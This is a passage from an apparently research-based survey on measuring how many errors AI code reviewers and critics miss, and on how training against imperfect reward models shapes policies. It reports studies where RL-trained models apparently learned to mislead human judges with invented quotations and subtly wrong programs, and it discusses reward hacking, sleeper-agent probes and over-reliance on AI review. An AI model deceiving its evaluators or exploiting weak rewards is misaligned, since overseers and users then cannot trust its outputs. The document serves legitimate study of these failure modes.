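The scoring rules in the previous section depend on the grader's recall, which developers can't measure directly in production because nobody has a complete list of errors. They can count the problems a critic reports and measure how often people agree with it, but they have to estimate how many errors it misses.

### Answers that one rater had called flawless

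McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers didn't involve code, although CriticGPT was trained on planted code bugs. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with access to the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

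The 24% covers only the answers that the critic had flagged, so it doesn't mean that reviewers with a critique find four times as many errors. Suppose unaided second raters would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. If the critic flagged 250 answers and these included all 60, unaided raters would also mark down 24% of the flagged ones. In that case, the critic would have helped choose which answers to check again, but its explanations would have added nothing.

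The reviewers had also read the critique, which may have helped them find an error they would have missed or led them to see one that doesn't exist. To separate these effects, researchers could give the same flagged answers to two groups of reviewers, show the critiques to only one group, and have experts settle the disagreements.

The number of poor answers a critic finds depends on how many answers it flags. If 24% of flagged answers are poor, a critic that flags 100 of the 1,000 answers would find 24 poor ones, fewer than the 60 that second raters would find by reading everything. A critic that flags 500 at the same rate would find 120.

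In the other 76% of cases, the reviewer saw no problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. A developer who automatically marked down every flagged answer would mostly penalize answers that reviewers still considered good. The critic is more useful for choosing which answers people should check. When McAleese and colleagues started with the answers whose critiques their reward model scored highest, they were more likely to catch a problem and saw fewer hallucinated problems.

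### When a comment is worth posting

Most of the newer evidence comes from code review tools. These tools read and comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base that programmers can discuss before merging them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company in October 2025.

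Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, and her colleagues deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want a comment to have the highest possible value of

$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F$$

where $p$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ the cost it saves if it is, $V$ the cost of checking it, and $F$ the additional damage from a false alarm. This is positive only if

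$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 20 minutes. If a bug would take up two hours later, a comment on it is worth posting when it is more than 21% likely to be correct. If the bug would take up half an hour, the threshold is 60%. If it would take up only 10 minutes, even a comment that is certain to be correct isn't worth posting.

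A reviewer that follows this rule often has low confidence in the subtle bugs it finds, so it will leave many of them unreported unless the possible damage is large. Teams can change the threshold with written instructions, which range from reporting only the most critical and most certain faults to reporting as much as possible.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that critics used in training need the opposite setting, one that catches as many mistakes as possible and accepts false alarms. A training critic can also receive extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. They don't report a training run that tests this advice, and false alarms do harm in training too, because they penalize correct answers. But if they are right, the production figures for deployed reviewers probably understate how many errors the same models would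 catch as training critics, and overstate how precise they would be.

AI critics review code changes more accurately when they have access to the rest of the code. Many earlier tools gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. When OpenAI let GPT-5 search the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further. In these comparisons, people rated reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects, not of code with planted bugs.

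### Voting and checking

GitHub gives the same pull request to several AI reviewers and merges their findings. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* describes two ways of filtering those findings. In Lite, the cheapest tier, the tool posts a comment only if enough of its four reviewers report the same issue. In the Balanced tier, another model checks the findings of three reviewers.

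The choice matters most for subtle bugs. Suppose four reviewers work independently, two votes are enough, and a checking model keeps 90% of real bugs and 20% of false alarms. The tool would then post the following shares.

| | Each reviewer reports it | At least one of four | Two votes | One report, then a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious bug | 60% | 97% | 82% | 88% |
| Subtle bug | 10% | 34% | 5% | 31% |
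| False alarm | 5% | 19% | 1% | 4% |

Voting discards nearly all the false alarms but also most of the subtle bugs, since two reviewers rarely find the same one. A good checking model can keep a bug that only one reviewer found. Its advantage over voting will be smaller in practice, because the checking model may also miss a subtle bug, and Dong's experiments showed that separate readings tend to find the same bugs.

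The checking model can also look for evidence outside the proposed change. In GitHub's example, a reviewer warned that an app could crash if a product was missing, but another file already handled that case, so the tool could drop the warning. Anthropic's tool combines both methods. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of an Anthropic post, several agents look for bugs, then others vote on each finding.

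GitHub also compared one model with two at the same cost. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in 219 pull requests, while the best setup with a single model caught 61.3%. The equal budget makes the comparison fair, since a developer could also spend the money on more readings by one model. The gain is modest, about ten more bugs caught if the set contained 200 critical bugs.

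In December 2026, GitHub reported live trials of the Lite and Balanced tiers on 1.4 million pull requests. It tested a third tier, Max, on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft.

| Tier | Reviewers | Filter | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | vote | 57% | $0.19 | about 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3 | checking model | 61% | $1.18 | about 4 minutes |
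| Max | 8, from three models | checking model | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

If each of 100 pull requests contained one issue, Lite would catch 57 for roughly $19 and Balanced 61 for $118, or about $25 for each additional issue. Going from Balanced to Max would cost about $112 for each additional issue. That could still be worth paying to catch a bug that would take down a service, but it is a lot to spend on every answer in a training run. Since Max ran only on the two companies' own code, part of its lead may come from the kind of changes it reviewed.

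### Which comments developers accept

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that 54% of the company's pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16% before it introduced the tool. The tool finds issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of fewer than 50 lines. In one case, it caught a single-line change that looked routine but would have broken a production service's login system. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

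The share of changes that get comments rose from 16% to 54%. A tool could raise this figure just by commenting more often, so it doesn't measure how many more bugs Anthropic catches. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which is the evidence that the comments are good.

But engineers can ignore a false comment without marking it as incorrect. If they marked only one false comment in ten, and 1% of all comments were marked, then 10% would be false. Other companies measure acceptance differently, and their results look less impressive.

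| Company | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | findings that engineers marked as incorrect | under 1% |
| GitHub (Balanced) | comments that pointed to real issues | 75% |
| OpenAI | comments that the author addressed with a code change | 52.7% |

A false comment that everyone ignores lowers OpenAI's figure but leaves Anthropic's unchanged. Correct comments that aren't worth acting on also lower OpenAI's figure, so it doesn't mean that 47% of the comments were wrong. More than 80% of developers' reactions to comments were positive, but developers who react may not be typical.

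A code change doesn't prove that the comment was right either. Programmers may follow a mistaken suggestion because it is harmless and quicker than arguing. At OpenAI, the coding model often helps make the change, so accepting a comment takes little effort. On the Claude Code team, every finding blocks the merge until someone fixes it or closes the discussion with a reason, according to @IT. This rule makes real bugs harder to ignore, but it also gives programmers a reason to comply with false findings.

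Acceptance rates can still be useful for comparing code from different sources. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote on its own. Authors made a change after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. The researchers conclude that the reviewer is about as effective on Codex's code as on human code.

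The conclusion is uncertain because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. If it misunderstands how a library works, it may write a bug and then miss it in review. The reviewer would then make fewer comments, just as it would if the code were better. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether the model learns to get around its own checks.

Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude produces about 80% of the code Anthropic merges and has also become the company's primary code reviewer.

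Martian's Code Review Bench tracks acceptance from outside the companies that make the tools. According to Kilo, whose own tool is in the benchmark, it follows review tools in open-source projects and records whether developers fix or ignore the issues raised. It also runs every tool on 50 selected pull requests with issues that people have verified. *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得* (Nakatsugawa, 2026), a post on CodeRabbit's own blog, reports that CodeRabbit had the highest F1 score in March 2026, at 51.2%. A tool with that score for both precision and recall would miss about half of the known issues, and about half of its comments would match none of them. The companies' own acceptance figures suggest much better performance, at least on precision.

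### Estimating recall without knowing all the bugs

GitHub's 219 pull requests come from *ReviewBench*, a benchmark for comparing review tools (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026). They span 187 public projects and 19 programming languages, and include a smaller share of tiny changes than GitHub as a whole. To build the list of known issues, GitHub collected possible findings from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, merged duplicates, and assessed each finding by the same criteria (Help Net Security, *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*, 2026).

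This list should be more complete than one based only on human comments, and later code changes can reveal bugs that reviewers missed. But it includes only bugs found through at least one of the sources. Since those sources included AI models, the list probably favours bugs that such models can find. The 66.2% is therefore recall on known critical bugs, and recall on all critical bugs is probably lower.

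Tools also find real bugs that aren't on the list of known issues. ReviewBench therefore has a second set of scores, in which an AI judge decides whether these extra findings are valid. This avoids counting a new discovery as a false alarm, but the judge may accept wrong claims. GitHub uses recall on the known issues as its main measure for comparing tools.

In production there is no list of known bugs, so GitHub estimates recall from how much additional human review is still needed. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 bugs. The tool catches 40, human reviewers then catch another 20, and nobody notices the remaining 40. The tool's measured recall is 67%, because it caught 40 of the 60 bugs that were noticed, but its true recall is 40%.

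Such an estimate can also rise when people become less careful. If reviewers trust the tool and find only 10 more bugs instead of 20, its measured recall rises to 80% while more bugs get through. Trębacz and colleagues consider this over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee. If GitHub's estimates of 57 to 67% come from the same method, they are more useful for comparing versions of the tool than for predicting how many bugs it will miss.

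In an earlier live trial, GitHub replaced Lite's single reviewer with several combined readings. Recall rose by 13.6% relative to the old version, and the cost per review fell by 8%. The share of comments that led to code changes rose by 8%, but an AI model classified which comments had led to changes.

OpenAI's test of how much computation a reviewer needs has a similar limit. It used issues that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, so it measures recall only on bugs that a similar reviewer had already caught. Even with little computation, the new reviewer found many of the severe ones again. It consistently found fewer in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and recall on Codex's code fell faster as computation was reduced. This is a concern for training, where most of the code a critic reads comes from a model and each review has to use little computation.

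Another method starts with bugs that reviewers missed. Greptile, which sells a review tool, took 50 bug fixes from five projects and traced each back to the change that introduced the bug. It then tested whether review tools would catch the bug in that change. These bugs occurred naturally and got past the projects' own checks, so they are close to what a developer would want to test.

The result depended heavily on who ran the test. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* reports that Greptile measured a recall of 82% for its own tool, while its competitor Augment Code later measured 45% for the same tool on the same projects. With 50 bugs, so large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Part of it may come from the list of bugs, because Greptile measured recall on 50 target bugs, and Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* notes that Augment had added more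 issues found by hand. Greptile's score also ignores unrelated false alarms, so a tool could improve it by commenting more. DeepSource and Qodo also sell review tools.

OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a simpler approach. A language model lists the suggestions from the company's review bot and human reviewers, then checks which ones ended up in the merged code. Precision is the share of the bot's suggestions that developers adopted, and recall is based on adopted suggestions from either source. Any team can compute these figures from its own records, but a bug that neither the bot nor a human reviewer mentioned doesn't lower them.

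### Bugs that still reach users

Counting faults after the merge avoids some of these problems, because a reverted change is better evidence of a real fault than an accepted comment. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that the number of merged pull requests on the Claude Code team more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%.

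The number of faults can rise even when the share of changes reverted falls. If a team reverts 20 of 1,000 changes, then doubles its output and lowers that share by 40%, it reverts 24 of 2,000, and users may encounter more faults in total.

The fall has other possible causes. The team also uses automated tests, security reviews and gradual releases, and better coding models may have made fewer mistakes. Smaller or more routine changes would lower the share too, and faults in recent changes have had less time to surface. The figures are consistent with a useful reviewer, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the reviewer.

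Fewer people may look for missed bugs as the tools improve. In March, Anthropic said its reviewer would leave the approval of changes to people. By November, it was selling an agent that can approve routine changes under a policy the customer sets. The Claude Code team no longer requires human approval for low-risk changes to Claude Code if the automated checks pass. A subtle bug in such a change may stay uncounted until it causes a visible failure.

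Some faults are also hard to find by reading code. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) reports that New Relic, which sells monitoring software, found that AI-written code caused nearly twice as many critical problems in running systems as engineers' peer-reviewed code. Some of these problems appeared only under real traffic or when the code interacted with other services. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI review, because the two groups differ in who wrote the code and perhaps in how people reviewed it.

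Claims about fewer bugs in production mostly come from companies with a commercial interest in them. In a customer story, OpenAI says CodeRabbit's customers reported 50% fewer production bugs, and CodeRabbit uses OpenAI's models. Trębacz and colleagues say merged changes at OpenAI now need follow-up fixes less often, but they give no number. A company could test such claims by turning its AI reviewer off for a random sample of low-risk changes and comparing how often those changes and the other low-risk changes later need fixes. It would need to follow both groups for months, since some bugs take that long to surface.

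## What training on a faulty detector does to the policy

To estimate how a detector's misses during a model's training affect the bugs the model later writes, researchers optimise answers against a detector, check the results by other means, and count the errors that remain. Production records are less useful because researchers can't tell from them which bugs those misses caused.

### When the top-scored program is wrong

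Best-of-N is the simplest case, because it uses the detector's scores without changing the policy. Gui and colleagues tested it on PPE, a public collection of answers by four language models, with 32 answers to each question. Thirteen reward models scored the answers on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python. For each of the 65 combinations of reward model and benchmark, the researchers compared the four highest-scored answers with all 32.

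In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top four answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, the Python benchmark.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Top four against the average | Best $N$ | Loss from best $N$ to $N = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
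| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

With Eurus, the higher-scored of two programs is correct slightly more often than a random one. But the top-scored of 32 is correct 5.9 percentage points less often than the top-scored of two (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). For the four models with a best $N$ of 1, any selection makes the chosen program less likely to be correct. A developer who used InternLM2-7B to pick from 32 programs would get a correct one 17 percentage points less often than a developer who took the first program the policy wrote. The losses for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B are less certain, because limiting $N$ did not reliably help with either model once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

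The highest-scoring wrong programs looked good. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often came with a description of the function. They were also 12.8 percentage points more likely to include an explanation outside the code, but 13.3 points less likely to contain examples or checks that a reader could run. These correlations don't prove that the explanations caused the high scores, but they fit the preference for elaborate wrong answers in RM-Bench's hard pairs.

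Gui and colleagues also tried to predict the failures. They split the questions in each combination into two halves, used one half to decide whether to limit $N$ and to what value, and tested the limit on the other half. They then swapped the halves and repeated the test. The limit clearly helped in 9 of 130 tests, eight of them on MBPP+. When they compared a test where the limit helped with one where it didn't, the correctness of the top four answers ranked the first as riskier 98.3% of the time. Ordinary rank accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. Developers can therefore find most of these failures by measuring rank accuracy on their own code tasks. Four of the six reward models in the table ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly.

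Limiting $N$ regained an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations. Picking an answer at random, with better odds for higher-ranked answers, regained the same amount.

A reward model's failure also depends on which policy wrote the programs it scores. When Eurus scored programs by Llama-3-8B, the four it ranked highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average. When it scored programs by Claude 3 Haiku, they were correct 12.7 points less often. The other five reward models also helped some policies and hurt others. So a developer can't test a reward model on one policy's code and assume the result holds for another.

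The results for mathematics are more reassuring. Four reward models chose among up to 256 answers to each of 500 problems, and none got reliably worse with more answers when given the question and answer in the usual format. One of them, based on Tulu 3, did get worse when given only the answer, presented as though a user had written it. Its choices were best with $N = 4$ answers and 6.0 points worse with $N = 256$. The decline was no longer reliable when the researchers restored the usual format and included a note saying the question was missing, so the unusual format seems to have mattered more than the lack of a question.

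None of these tests can rule out a decline at larger $N$, where a defect that affects only the highest scores would begin to matter.

### What people accept after training

Best-of-N can only pick from answers the policy already gives, while training can also make new kinds of answer common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues trained two small models and asked people to judge their answers from before and after training. They chose tasks with known correct answers so they could tell when the judges were wrong.

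For the reading task, they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. For the programming task, a DeepSeek-Coder model of the same size wrote solutions to problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A solution counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

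They trained these models with PPO on three different rewards:

- for reading, a reward model fitted to people's judgements of answers and arguments on this same task, made without a time limit;
- also for reading, a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena;
- for programming, 1 point if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward uses no learned model because Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train one. Instead, it imitates how people check programs. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Their verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with true correctness but 0.59 with the two-test reward, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

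Thirty-five freelancers, all native English speakers, judged the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. The freelancers had 3 minutes per answer and could see the passage, while the students had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the original or the trained model, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct judgements. They stated their confidence that each answer was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

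| Reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, same-task judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of correct and wrong answers can't explain the increase. People caught about 70% of the model's wrong programs before training and 52% after it.

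In the reading task, evaluators chose between two options, and even before the policy was trained they were wrong more than 40% of the time, not much better than guessing. This is unsurprising, because they had three minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about 15 minutes. After the policy was trained, they accepted 65 to 70% of the wrong answers, more than the 50% expected from guessing, so its arguments had evidently persuaded them.

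Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly. In one example, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with an invented quotation full of economic figures. The evaluator agreed and cited the figures as a reason. The original model's arguments were easier to reject because they sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

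The trained programming model made fewer mistakes that people could spot at a glance, such as reading past the end of a list. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, fewer than half as many as the original model's program passed. Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 for the original model's, and writing slightly more tests.

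Wen and colleagues describe this as learning to mislead people, but a simpler process could produce the same figures. Suppose evaluators reject 95% of wrong programs that fail a simple test and 33% of those that pass all the simple tests. If 60% of the wrong programs fail a simple test, evaluators accept 30% of all wrong programs. If training reduces that share to 31%, they accept 48%. Evaluators still judge each kind of program as well as before, and the model doesn't need a strategy for deceiving them. It only has to make fewer of the errors that the reward penalises. Under either explanation, the harm to a user who relies on a quick check is the same.

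The lack of improvement in correctness is less easily explained. The two-test reward gives correct programs and subtly wrong ones the same score, so it doesn't favour the wrong ones. Suppose 20% of a policy's programs for a certain problem are correct, 30% are wrong but pass the two tests, and 50% fail them. Training that removed the failing programs and left the others in proportion would double the share of correct programs to 40%. One explanation is that the model already solved the easy problems and could not solve the hard ones at all, so on hard problems it could only move from obvious failures to subtle ones. It may also have found new programs that pass simple tests without solving the problem.

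### The run with a correct reward

Wen and colleagues also trained both models on true correctness, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing all the tests. People then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions in each task.

This time correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that people accepted grew much less than it had with the flawed rewards. On programming tasks, people also became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. On reading questions, the arguments were often unconvincing and left people unsure, because the reward depended only on which option the policy chose, not on its argument.

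The runs started from the same models and used the same training method, so if reinforcement learning made wrong answers more persuasive whatever the reward, the run with the correct reward should have shown a similar effect. For programs, the comparison is also between a weak detector and a strong one: training on two tests left correctness almost unchanged, while training on all the tests improved it. But those same tests defined correctness, so the result doesn't cover bugs that the full set of tests misses.

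Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Such probes had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs of a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. But the probe did little better than guessing on programs from the model trained with the two-test reward. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that finds deliberately trained sabotage will also find the errors that ordinary training leaves behind.

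The activations may still contain a sign of the error. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats such a result as a failure to transfer from one task to another, since the probe learned from different examples and another probe might find a signal. It also explains why citations are vulnerable to a flawed reward. Someone has to check the references to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and preference collection usually skips that laborious step.

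### Problems with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these results. They concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, which may explain much of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

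One possible problem is that Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens at a time, so it couldn't have read an average passage in full. Wen and colleagues' appendix lists only the question and the options as the reading model's training input, although some of the model's arguments quote the passage. A commenter in the discussion *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* used an AI model to search the original code, and it reported truncated inputs, but the commenter had not verified this.

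A model that lacks the part of the passage with the answer has little chance of becoming more accurate, but it can still learn to argue better. If the reward model lacks the passage too, it can't check an invented quotation, so it can reward only how convincing the argument sounds. Approval would then almost inevitably rise without correctness rising, which would reveal little about RLHF in which both models have the evidence. The gain under the correct reward suggests that the reading model could learn something about the right answers, but a model can sometimes pick the likelier of two options without reading the text.

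Another commenter in the same discussion said that Wen defended the set-up as realistic and cited two papers in support, but the commenter was not persuaded. This second-hand account is weak evidence about how good the defence was.

The failed replication also has limits. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups, so the other two still lack an independent test. They don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers from these particular trained models, but the training bugs undermine the inference that a standard, correctly implemented RLHF run would produce such a model.

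The programming experiment is easier to interpret because its reward is explicit. After training on two simple tests, the policy still wrote many programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. This is strong evidence about rewards based on a few tests, but weaker evidence about learned reward models, which can make different mistakes. The setup is also artificial, since a developer with 34 good tests would have no reason to use only the two easiest.

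### Benchmark scores and trained policies

If missed errors survive training, a reward model that misses fewer of them should train a better policy. RM-Bench tested this with four reward models, each fitted to a different preference dataset, and the policy trained with each one. The reward models' RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 ($p = 0.07$) with their policies' results in mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench.

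These values come from twelve data points, with four reward models each tested in three subjects. With twelve independent points, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.55 would run from about −0.03 to 0.85, and these points aren't fully independent because each reward model appears three times. The analysis also used the hard score for mathematics and safety but the normal score for code, on the grounds that programs tend to share one style. That choice is reasonable, but a different one might have changed the correlation. The result is encouraging but does not establish how well RM-Bench predicts a policy's errors.

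The link was clearer for style. Reward models with higher hard scores on factual pairs trained policies that depended less on length and formatting to do well, but there were only four policies to compare.

Malik and colleagues had much more data for best-of-N, where they used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 on seven benchmarks. Each reward model's average result across these benchmarks was compared with its score on RewardBench 2, and the correlation was 0.87. Of RewardBench 2's six parts, the factuality questions best predicted the average result. This suggests that the ability to notice false claims is useful well beyond questions of fact.

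But the correlation was lower for PopQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Malik and colleagues also deliberately used a fairly weak policy. Stronger models gave so many correct answers that choosing among 16 of them mattered less, and the benchmark results stopped agreeing with each other. The figure of 0.87 therefore measures how well the score predicts selection when a policy still makes many mistakes.

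Predictions were much worse for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu policy with PPO against each of 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine benchmarks. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1. Five of the 17 reward models show the pattern.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
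| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model in the first row had the highest score on RewardBench 2 and was the best at choosing among finished answers, but training against it barely improved the policy. The model in the fourth row scored 23 points lower on the benchmark and trained a much better policy. (The last two columns average over different benchmarks, so only comparisons within a column make sense.)

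Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the result of PPO is 0.72. That figure depends on three models that Malik and colleagues trained on reversed preferences. Among the other 14, the correlation is −0.72. The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but it can't predict which of the decent ones will give better PPO results.

### Why the origin of the reward model matters

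The highest-scoring reward models in this set happened to come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and all of them trained the Tulu policy poorly, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. Accuracy made almost no difference among the nine reward models that came from Tulu models and learned from preferences on the same kind of prompts as the PPO run. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies they trained all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

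The Tulu and Llama Instruct models both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base and differ only in the training that followed. This small difference in origin lowered the average benchmark score by 4 to 6 points. Building the reward model from Tulu but fitting it only to Skywork's preferences, which involve different prompts, lowered the score by 2 to 3 points. Repeating the runs with the Llama-based reward models and a weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap.

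Malik and colleagues don't establish what causes the loss. One possibility is that a reward model scores answers more reliably when they resemble those of the model it was trained from, which would matter more as PPO moves the policy away from its starting answers. Another is that the scores lie too close together, which Razin and colleagues found slows learning. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to track the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores on the policy's own answers during training.

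Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. This should avoid the loss from mismatched base models, but it may make subtle errors harder to catch. A reward model built from the same base as the policy probably lacks some of the same knowledge, so it would fail to penalise false claims that result from those shared gaps. The average over nine benchmarks wouldn't show whether such errors became more common.

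The PPO results also leave out some of the damage a flawed reward can do, because Malik and colleagues report the best version of each policy from any point in training. If a policy improved at first and then began to exploit the reward model, the table shows its score before the decline. A developer who regularly tests the policy on independent tasks can also stop at that point, but only if those tests reveal the errors the reward model misses.

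### Training on critiques and checked claims

Developers can also derive the reward from a critic or a checker. The evidence on trained policies comes mostly from small open models. In Chen and colleagues' run, training roughly halved the number of unsupported claims per answer from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The 4-billion-parameter model in *Critique-Coder* wrote slightly more programs that passed their tests when its training included judging other solutions. Both results suggest that an imperfect signal can still improve a policy.

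But neither shows how many of the remaining errors are subtle. Training can reduce the total number of errors while increasing the share that a reader won't notice. If it removes 80 of 100 obvious bugs and 5 of 50 subtle ones, the total falls from 150 to 65, but the share of subtle bugs rises from a third to 69%. The user is better off overall, although a quick review now catches a smaller fraction of the bugs.

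McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on labels made with CriticGPT's help, so their results don't show how much such labels would improve one. The new labels will change little if the critic mainly finds errors that the old reward model already penalised. But if it finds common errors that used to earn above-average scores, even a modest increase in recall could matter, because training on the old reward reinforced those errors.

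Developers' reports about their own systems are harder to connect to the training signal. OpenAI, for example, reports less frequent follow-up fixes, and Anthropic reports a lower share of reverted changes. These reports are relevant to current practice because they concern much larger models than the experiments do. But neither company compares two policies that differ only in the detector used to train them, or reports which kinds of bug remain.
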